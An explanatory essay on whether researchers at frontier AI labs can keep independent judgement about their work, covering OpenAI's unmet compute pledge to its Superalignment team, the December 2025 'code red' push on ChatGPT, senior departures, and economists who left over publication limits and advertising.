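# Can employees of AI labs keep independent judgement about which work to do?

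## What the lab controls and what the employee decides

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm. Some employees joined to make AI less dangerous, and others to study a question that needs more computing power than a university can afford. The company assigns their work and chooses it partly on the basis of revenue and competition. Independent judgement here means forming one's own view of whether work is worth doing and being able to act on that view, whatever the employer prefers.

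Work in a lab runs roughly from research to product. Research teams design a model and train it on huge amounts of text and other data. Other teams refine the trained model until it follows instructions reliably, and product teams turn it into paid products such as chatbots and coding tools. Safety researchers test the models for dangerous behaviour and look for ways to prevent it, while governance and security staff write the rules for releasing a model and protect it from theft. The divisions between these groups change with the business strategy. The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI was merging ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its interface for outside developers into one core product team, and had already closed side projects such as the video generator Sora. Greg Brockman, the company's president,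 took charge of product strategy while continuing to supervise the expansion of its computing infrastructure.

### The employer's means of control

A lab controls a researcher's work most directly through managers, who assign researchers to projects and take them off. Limiting a team's computing power can have the same effect. Most AI research consists of training and testing models, so a team without enough chips cannot find out whether its ideas work. A safety team at OpenAI faced this problem when it received far less than the fifth of the company's computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised, according to half a dozen sources cited by Fortune (2024). Limits on hiring work in a similar way. A researcher whose project needs five people, but who may not hire any, will pick a smaller project or join somebody else's.

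Promotions show staff which work the company values, so a researcher who wants more responsibility has a reason to choose a project that ends in a product launch, even if nobody suggests it. A lab can also refuse permission to publish, and a researcher who expects a refusal may never begin the study. An employee who is dismissed loses access to the lab's models, data and colleagues, and the possibility of dismissal affects how hard people argue against an assignment.

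Labs also pay employees in shares, which vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them on a set schedule. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic's outstanding options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) had a paper value of $98.2 billion, and only about half of that had vested, according to the company's filing for its share sale, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The average fixed price was $2.89 a share, while investors in November paid $83. Employees cannot sell all their vested holdings immediately. Eligible staff could sell up to 10 per cent from the first day of trading, and a further 35 per cent once the company had released its annual results for 2026. The filing does not show how the options are spread across the workforce, so it cannot be used to work out what a typical researcher stands to lose. Employees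 normally give up whatever has not vested if they resign early, and while they stay they own an asset whose price depends on the company's commercial success.

Employees have little formal say over the lab. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic gives its founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the special shares it issues to other employees carry votes only on a limited set of questions. An independent trust can elect a majority of the directors. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees acting together could overrule that trust. If so, employees' votes could matter, but only when they side with the founders.

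### Why direction is not yet a loss of judgement

There are good reasons for a company to direct its staff. Hundreds of people have to work on the same model, chips are scarce, and somebody must decide which experiments run first. Managers often know things that a single researcher does not, such as what customers complain about or what the security team has just found. Revenue also pays for research. In a memo to OpenAI's employees on 3 December 2026, quoted in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026), Brockman argued that the company's earnings help fund the research and computing that make new capabilities cheaper and more widely available. He also asked staff to resist business pressures "which get in the way of the mission".

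A lab can also direct employees towards safety work. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would need to direct its talent towards checking that its systems are safe and secure even more than before, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An engineer whom a lab moves from product work to safety testing may have no more say than one it moves the other way.

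An employee can follow instructions and still exercise independent judgement. An engineer may think an assignment is second best, tell the manager so, and carry it out anyway because the stakes are low or because the manager could well be right. Keeping independent judgement is harder when an assignment should not go ahead, because the engineer has to notice the problem and then be able to refuse the work, report it or leave.

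People can fail that test in two ways. They may judge rightly but be unable to act on their judgement. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses "golden handcuffs" for pay that keeps people in a job after they have concluded that they should leave. People may also stop judging rightly. Some of those whom 80,000 Hours consulted advised against lab jobs altogether because colleagues' influence might change a newcomer's mind for reasons the newcomer would not endorse.

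These two failures need different remedies. Savings, another job offer or legal protection will help an employee who knows the work is wrong but can't risk saying so. They won't help an employee who no longer sees anything wrong. That employee would need an outside check, perhaps friends in another field or a written record of earlier convictions. The two failures probably reinforce each other, since someone who can't afford to leave has a strong motive to decide that the work is fine.

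The pressure may be open or not, and Brockman's memo is an open case. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that he told staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it and to plan around six months, not two years. He made exceptions for some long-term bets, including drug development. Because the pressure is open, a researcher with a three-year project can read the memo, see where the project stands, and argue for an exception or look for another job.

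Drift is a gradual change in a person's views or standards that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. It can happen without anyone giving an order, so the employee gets no clear moment to object. Some changes of mind are not drift, and 80,000 Hours allows that colleagues may persuade a newcomer with good arguments, which would improve the newcomer's beliefs. But an employee who has come to worry less about AI will find it hard to tell whether the arguments or the company's influence changed their mind. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely at companies that already take the risks somewhat seriously, and it bases its warning about drift on conversations with advisers, not measurement. Open pressure can also turn into drift. Staff who spend years ranking projects by revenue may come to believe that revenue is what makes a project worth doing.

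### Capabilities, safety and net-negative work

To judge well, an employee also needs some idea of how a piece of work affects the world, and the usual labels are poor guides to that. Capabilities work makes AI models more powerful or more useful to customers. Safety work is meant to reduce the harm AI models may do. Work is net-negative if its total expected harm to the world exceeds its total expected benefit. Because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its intention, a single project can be both, and you can't tell from either label whether it is net-negative.

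Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard example. After its first training, a language model only predicts how a text continues, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To change this, people rate or compare several of the model's answers. Engineers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first over many rounds so that the second scores its answers higher. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, developed the modern form of RLHF in the late 2010s. They reasoned that people can often recognise good behaviour when they cannot write down a formula for it. The method worked, and it also made chatbots saleable, because customers will pay for a model that does what they ask. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

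80,000 Hours says that RLHF is helpful for controlling models, but that it arguably sped up the whole field and so left less time to deal with the remaining risks. It guesses that much research of this kind still reduces risk on balance, though it acknowledges that people in the field disagree sharply about which research does.

Much of that disagreement is about which effects to count. According to the same guide's 2024 revision, the main argument against lab work is that the great majority of jobs there speed up progress towards very powerful AI, either through research or by making the company more successful. Building larger models probably contributes most. Refining finished models contributes less directly, but better products attract investment, which pays for larger models. On the other side, a slowdown now might only lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, because the world's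 supply of chips would keep growing in the meantime. An unusually responsible company that stays ahead may also limit the damage careless ones do. That last argument works only for someone who trusts a particular company, and employees are badly placed to judge whether their own employer deserves that trust.

Declining a harmful job at an AI lab would make some difference, though people often excuse taking one by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours argues that a lab generally hires the candidate it expects to do the work best, so the next in line would probably do it less well. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest labs are short of talent.

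The line between safety work and capabilities work has become no clearer since. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have denied that safety and capability inherently conflict. They point out that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. When these models fail to do so, however, the consequences can be more severe. A researcher who makes a model more obedient can truthfully describe the job as safety work or as capabilities work.

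### The commercial setting in late 2026

Employees describe the race between labs in much the same way whether they leave or stay. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that its staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. People who speak out or sign letters may be more worried than their colleagues, so these examples don't establish the average view, but they do show that some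 employees could recognize the pressure and describe it publicly while still employed at a lab.

A few researchers have more independence than the rest. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes a small group who command extraordinary pay and can choose among labs. Some want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing, and some fear that AI will soon automate enough of their work to end their bargaining power. They also ask for computing power, influence over what the lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach, so high demand for their skills can give them some independence. But the moves that Axios lists are mostly from one AI developer to another, so changing employers doesn't necessarily take a researcher out of the race. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. A source told Axios that Amodei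 has worried that new recruits come to Anthropic for the money and not the mission.

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record belonged to SpaceX, owner of the AI developer xAI, which raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic took in $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and has committed to about $900 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Its workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four in five employees have been there for less than two years. *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, from the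 Greek business site newmoney, reports that Anthropic warned investors that competition, the loss of senior people or its very fast growth could lead it away from its mission and damage its culture.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. It filed confidentially in June, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an offering in 2026, citing the work still to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Investors expect a listing in 2027, which the company will approach under financial strain. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal target. OpenAI has also committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end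 of the decade. News of the shortfall broke on 3 December, the day Brockman sent staff his memo about revenue.

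## OpenAI's computing power, from the safety team of 2023 to the ChatGPT push of 2026

Researchers at OpenAI who want to run a large experiment have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, which carries a Financial Times report based on ten current and former employees. An executive can therefore end a line of research without telling anyone to stop. If the executive refuses the request or grants too few credits, the researchers keep their jobs but can't test their idea.

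In 2024, a safety team that OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power complained about how the company was allocating it. In 2026, similar complaints came mostly from people doing exploratory research while the company hurried to improve ChatGPT.

### The promise of July 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran its work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that existing methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), would not be enough because they depend on people supervising the model, and people can't reliably supervise AI much smarter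 than they are.

The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power so that it could take over much of the work. To get there, the researchers would train models to help people evaluate other models, search automatically for bad behaviour and for its traces inside a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. All of this meant training or running large models, so the team's computing budget would largely determine how much of the plan it could try.

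OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem ("compute" means computing power). AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount". He also wrote that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one.

The promise also gave safety-minded employees a reason to stay. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated its history for the New Yorker in April 2026, and thezvi quotes their findings in *OpenAI #16*. In the spring of 2023 Sam Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize for alignment research and argued for an in-house team. The computing power pledged to that team was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told the New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".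 People deciding whether OpenAI was a good place to work on safety could reasonably count the promised computing power in its favour.

### What the team received

Less than a year later the Superalignment team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter, and that Superalignment's never came close to the promised share. Between budget meetings, a team could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute, to start something new. Senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

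Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told The New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed the company was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

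In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. But one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of chips had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagree about when the safety team began having trouble getting chips. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team's access to chips got worse after that, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problem had existed from the start. Murati's reported answer to Leike fits the second account better, since a commitment that was never realistic can't have failed only because Sutskever left. Both accounts may be partly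 right, and in either case the team's budget depended on its standing with senior managers and hardly at all on the published promise.

Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that the disagreement had reached "a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. In September, William Saunders (2024), a former member, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

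More safety staff left over the summer. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI able to do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 were left by August. Those who left included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, another co-founder. Kokotajlo thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

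That count comes from one former employee with a strong view of the company, who said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. It covers several teams, so it can't show how many people left because they lacked chips. Some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Kokotajlo had thought about leaving before the fight over Altman's dismissal, and he said that in retrospect he should have left then.

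OpenAI presented the end of the team as a change of method. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would concentrate more on testing the models then in development, with "a very tight feedback loop", than on theories about controlling future ones. The company also said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm so that they would not be "cloistered", as Holmes put it in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. The change has some merit, because safety researchers who sit beside the people training a model have more chance of affecting what the company releases. But the Superalignment team was studying a problem that had not yet arisen in any current product, and once its members had scattered, OpenAI no longer had a dedicated team to request chips for that work.

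### Why nobody could enforce the promise

The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount did not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units that summer and doubled its stock every year. The promised 20 units would be 20 per cent of the total in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and 2.5 per cent in the fourth. Anyone who read the announcement as promising a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would come to own expected far more than the company had offered.

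The schedule was just as vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it was supposed to get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the last. If the company meant 20 per cent every year, the New Yorker's figures show a large shortfall. Even 2 per cent of the total would equal a fifth of the July 2023 stock only if OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold in about ten months. If the company meant to leave most of the spending until the end, 1 or 2 per cent was on schedule. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say in late 2026 that the deadline had not passed. But the team had a four-year research plan and could do little with chips that might arrive after its members had left.

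OpenAI could also argue about who the chips were for. In the announcement, it dedicated them to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its chief basic research bet, said that many other teams would contribute, and treated work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as separate. A year later the company described the pledge more broadly. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told a group of US senators in a letter that the company was still upholding its promise of 20 per cent for safety-related research over multiple years. He added that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, not to one team.

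Under Kwon's description, checking a new version of ChatGPT for harmful answers might count towards the total, and OpenAI could reach its target while giving Leike's researchers almost nothing. Altman has since used an even looser term, telling the New Yorker that the company would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. When the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad), an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

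Even a precise promise would have needed somebody to enforce it. The executives who set the quarterly budgets also had to find chips for products, so any chip they gave to Superalignment was unavailable for their other targets. The team could ask again, complain to Murati, or leave. It had no outside body to appeal to, and nobody has reported that the pledge appeared in any employee's contract. Telling the public was risky because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened the shares of former staff who criticised it.

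The senators had more leverage than the team did, but they didn't get a number either. In a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the 20 per cent commitment. If so, they asked it to describe the steps it was taking, and if not, to state what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research. OpenAI answered that it was honouring the commitment, so the only question that asked for a figure didn't apply.

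### The "code red" of December 2025

By the end of 2025 OpenAI was defending ChatGPT against competition from Google. Google had released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November, and its Gemini chatbot had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better tailored to each user, and to answer a wider range of questions. PPC Land's *OpenAI delays advertising to combat Google's AI competition* reports that he set up daily calls for those responsible for the improvements and encouraged staff to transfer temporarily between teams.

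Other projects had to wait, including AI agents for health and shopping and a personal assistant called Pulse, all of which OpenAI had unveiled only months before, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI's code red crisis memo teases new model and ads in ChatGPT* notes. Altman also postponed advertising, which would have brought in money, so the memo did not simply put revenue ahead of research. He seems to have judged that losing users to Google was the greater danger. Google could afford a long fight. Garfinkle (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's 'code red'*, quotes colleagues at Fortune who pointed to the tens of billions of dollars in cash held by OpenAI's biggest rivals.

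The memo was open pressure, because everyone could see which work had priority. Altman described the transfers as temporary. The Financial Times' sources described less explicit pressure that had been going on for months. They said that researchers who worked on anything other than large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, often had their requests for computing credits refused or received too little to validate their research. Receiving too little can do more damage than a refusal. The benefits of some methods appear only at large scale, so a trial with too little computing power may produce a poor result, which is then used as an argument against the next request.

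The teams behind Sora and OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, felt neglected because managers saw their work as less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said the company had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. A former senior employee said OpenAI was willing in theory to support other research, but made it so hard to get resources that "you always felt like a second-class citizen". Another person said life outside the central teams had become "increasingly political".

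Ten people are a small part of OpenAI's staff, and those who talk to reporters may be unhappier than the rest. But some of the ten sympathized with the company. One former employee described a "cut-throat race" in which every company wants the best model each quarter, and said such a race often forces a company to focus on what it already does well.

### Jerry Tworek and Bill Peebles

Jerry Tworek's case shows that a strong record did not guarantee a researcher resources. He joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and became a vice-president of research. He led its work on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and helped create o1, the company's first such model. He then wanted to work on continual learning. Standard language models stay largely fixed after training, but continual learning would let a model keep absorbing new information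 without losing what it had already learned.

Tworek asked for more computing power and staff. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders turned him down, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the company's existing language-model design was more promising. OpenAI sided with Pachocki, according to the summary of a Wired report in Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*. In January 2026 Tworek left to pursue research he described as "hard to do at OpenAI".

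The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises a podcast interview in which he gave a fuller explanation. He wanted to do risky fundamental research, and thought he no longer could at a company that put measures such as user growth first. He said rigid divisions between teams made it hard to work on anything that crossed them. He also thinks AI researchers are paid so much that they don't want to risk their jobs, so they go after short-term successes. If he is right, the record of refused requests understates the problem, because many cautious researchers will never have made a request.

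OpenAI had reportedly just stopped making new employees wait before they owned any of their shares. The Decoder suggests this might encourage bolder choices, since a researcher with less to lose can more easily pursue an unpopular idea. That effect is plausible, but competition for staff seems the more likely motive.

Tworek didn't think another big lab would have suited him better. He said they were all refining the same technology and selling products that barely differed. But he praised Anthropic for its focus and for how much it had achieved with fewer chips and a smaller team. A similar focus at OpenAI had left no room for his project.

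Start-ups offer more freedom but have fewer chips. When several leading researchers left Thinking Machines, the company Murati founded after OpenAI, in January 2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that limited access to computing power may have been one reason, along with the very large pay packages OpenAI was offering people to return. Even the established labs complain that they lack the data centre capacity for exploratory research. A researcher who leaves over a refused request may therefore find that the new employer is willing to run the experiment but lacks the computing power.

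Bill Peebles, who led Sora, left OpenAI in April 2026, a month after the company decided to close the product. In a farewell note, which TechYes reproduces from a report in The Verge, he wrote that it is tempting to "mode collapse to the most important thing". In machine learning, mode collapse happens when a model ends up producing only a few kinds of output. He argued that a research lab can thrive in the long run only by "cultivating entropy", meaning keeping up a variety of projects that were not planned from the top. He did not accuse anyone of blocking him. He thanked Altman, Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, for letting his team work away from the main roadmap, and wrote that Altman understood the point deeply.

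The commercial case against Sora was strong. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reports that Sora peaked at around a million users, fell below 500,000 and cost roughly $1 million a day to run, or more than $2 a day for each remaining user. Kevin Weil, who led the OpenAI for Science group, announced his departure on the same day as Peebles. OpenAI was dividing that group's work among its other research teams.

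### OpenAI's reply

Chen rejected the Financial Times' account. He said long-term, foundational research remained central to OpenAI and still took up "the majority of our compute and investment". He spoke of hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves, on long-range questions "beyond any single product". He argued that putting research into real-world use made the science stronger, because it sped up feedback and learning and made the work more rigorous. He added that the company had never been more confident in its long-term plan to build an automated researcher.

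In an interview with Kantrowitz that April (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), Brockman argued for concentrating OpenAI's computing power on fewer projects. He said the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and a system that can solve hard problems for people, and that it lacked the computing power even for those. Sora's models belonged to a different branch of the technology from the GPT series that runs ChatGPT, and developing both with limited chips was very hard. OpenAI kept image generation because it had rebuilt the feature on the GPT design, so improvements to one could help the other. The company would continue research on Sora's methods for robotics.

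He also compared a company's projects to vectors, which tend to cancel out when they point in random directions but add up when they all point the same way. Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting so heavily on text models. "Absolutely, yes," Brockman replied, adding that a company in this field has to make a bet. He acknowledged that deciding who gets computing power was causing more pain inside OpenAI over time.

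Brockman's comparison suits engineering better than research. Teams that build incompatible versions of one product get in each other's way, but failed experiments don't cancel out successful ones, and one unexpected success can make up for many failures, as Peebles meant by his remark about entropy. Still, every experiment uses chips that another could have used. Brockman and Peebles disagree about how many chips a company under pressure from Google can spare for ideas that will probably fail, and a good record or a strong conviction doesn't settle that question.

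Chen and the employees may both be telling the truth. Suppose OpenAI spends 60 per cent of its computing power on research, and nearly all of that on language models. Chen would then be right that research takes the majority, and a researcher working on something else would be right that there is nothing left. Chen's claim also depends on what he counts as foundational research, which could include a long project to make GPT models reason better, even though its results will go straight into ChatGPT.

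OpenAI would have to publish how it divides its chips between serving customers, training models for release, exploratory work on language models and exploratory work on everything else to settle the argument. The figures would need to cover the quarters before and after December 2025 and give amounts as well as shares, because a group whose allocation goes from 10 units out of 100 to 15 out of 300 has more chips but half the share. It would also help to know how much each team had asked for, since OpenAI could have a large research budget and still refuse every unusual proposal.

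Settling the older dispute over Superalignment would take less information: how much computing power OpenAI had secured on 5 July 2023, how much it has since used to work on aligning superintelligence, on which chips, and which projects it counted. Chen's statement contains no amounts that an outsider could check, and OpenAI's answer to the senators did not include the percentage they had asked about. The 1 to 2 per cent reported by the New Yorker is the most specific figure for the safety team, but it relies on four people's accounts and doesn't include what the company used for safety work elsewhere.

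### A refused project and harmful work

Most of the complaints in 2026 came from people who could not do the research they wanted. Tworek had an idea, but the chief scientist thought another was better, and a company with too few chips for all its proposals has to refuse many of them. Nobody has reported that OpenAI asked him to do anything he thought was wrong. He kept his independent judgement, because he formed his own view, argued for it and gave up his job when he lost the argument.

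Someone worried about AI might even be glad that Tworek's project was refused. He regards continual learning as one of the last building blocks of AGI, which makes it ambitious capabilities work. It could also make safety testing harder, since a model that keeps learning after release may come to behave differently from the version testers examined. A researcher's frustration is very weak evidence of whether the refused project would have done good.

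Leike's team also lost a project, but more depended on theirs. OpenAI had presented Superalignment as its way of dealing with a danger that its own products might create, yet it kept building more powerful models while the team was short of computing power. The team's members had to ask whether their presence was still reducing the danger or mainly reassuring other people that somebody was dealing with it. Critics use the word "safetywashing" for safety research that improves a company's image without making its products safer. Leike's remark about a retention tool suggests that the promise of computing power helped to reassure OpenAI's own employees. The remark doesn't prove that Altman made the promise for that purpose, and he may have meant it before the competition for chips grew worse.

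Andrea Vallone's departure looks closer to Leike's than to Tworek's. She led research on how OpenAI's models should behave, and two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that the company had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. If that description is accurate, she was responsible for preventing a harm without the means to do it. She joined Anthropic in January 2026 and did not comment. Other departures were over the company's conduct, not chips. The economist Tom Cunningham left in 2025 over what he saw as pressure to promote the company, and The Next Web reports that some executives left because of ethical concerns about a contract with the US Defense Department.

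The reasons for the most recent exits are less clear than in 2024. OpenAI's head of safety and head of ethics left in August 2026, in the same week as Brad Lightcap, its former chief operating officer. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described the departures as a long-overdue clear-out of underperforming leaders.

Researchers whose projects are refused can still end up doing work they think is harmful. A researcher who has no chips but wants to stay at OpenAI will probably look for a team that has some, and after the code red that often meant a team working on ChatGPT. The move would merely disappoint someone who thinks ChatGPT does more good than harm, but a researcher who thinks it is harmful to speed up the race between labs would be doing work they might have refused if a manager had assigned it. The employees who spoke to the Financial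 Times complained of neglect and rejected requests, and none accused OpenAI of steering people into harmful work in this way. But a researcher who had made that move could not point to an order, and might remember it as their own choice.

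## OpenAI's economists and its advertising plans: research that could embarrass the employer

Economists need far fewer chips than Jerry Tworek did. To find out whether ChatGPT is replacing office workers, they mainly need records of how people use it, which OpenAI has. They are more likely to clash with the company once they have a result and want to publish it under OpenAI's name.

### Tom Cunningham and the economic research team

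Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what it could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), a summary of a WIRED investigation. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team left around the same time.

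Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on economic harm, such as job losses, and preferred to promote good news, like a finding that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that an economist who had previously worked with the company also alleged that it increasingly published work that glorified its technology. The headline goes further than the evidence, since Cunningham reportedly described a conflict between two jobs, and none of these accounts identifies a study that OpenAI stopped.

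In late 2024 the team also moved from a policy research group to one under OpenAI's first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, who reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes Lehane as an expert in damage control who once worked for Bill Clinton. Nobody has reported that Lehane altered a study, but the economists' findings now went up to an executive with an obvious interest in how the company looks.

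OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff after Cunningham left that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because the company also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes", and that it should build solutions as well as publish research. If managers applied that literally, unfavourable studies would take more work than favourable ones, because an economist who found that ChatGPT destroys jobs would also need to propose a remedy.

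The team's work since then weighs somewhat against the charge. *The “How” and “Why”*, an OpenAI post about how the economists choose their topics, includes layoffs among the things they measure. According to Morningstar, in April 2026 they published an estimate that 18 per cent of US jobs, or nearly 30 million, were at relatively higher risk of disappearing in the near term. OpenAI's critics could easily use that figure. They also concluded that most of those jobs were more likely to be reorganised or to grow in number than to vanish. Economists might well reach that conclusion either by following the evidence freely or because they knew what their employer hoped to hear.

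### Zoë Hitzig and the questions OpenAI stopped asking

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, an economist who studies privacy and transparency in markets, resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026. The company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT that week. Hitzig had spent two years there helping to shape how it built and priced its models, and guiding its early safety policies.

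She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted. She had joined to help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would create, but gradually came to think that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". The advertising test confirmed this for her. She doesn't list the questions, but most of the essay is about one of them: what happens when a company sells advertising based on people's private conversations.

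Hitzig doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself, since AI is expensive to run and advertising can keep it available to people who can't pay. She says users have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden purpose, and she worries that advertisers could exploit that record in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements, put them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT wrote. She expected the first version to follow those rules, but feared that advertising revenue would give the company strong reasons to break them later. She wrote that Facebook had once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and had abandoned both under similar pressure.

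This forecast rests mostly on the comparison with Facebook. Hitzig gives no example of a study that OpenAI refused to run. Her claim that the company already tries to maximise its daily users relies on press reports rather than anything she saw herself, perhaps because she still had a duty of confidentiality. Her essay is better evidence of why she left than of what OpenAI's remaining researchers could study.

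While she worked at OpenAI, Zoë Hitzig was able to discuss in general terms how a company's incentives can diverge from its users'. She did so in an interview recorded weeks before she resigned, which the podcast released as *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here’s What She Told Us Weeks Before*. After she left, she could criticise OpenAI's own advertising strategy, as she did in the essay and on a Harvard Kennedy School podcast. She also held a Harvard fellowship alongside her OpenAI job, so she had another position to go to.

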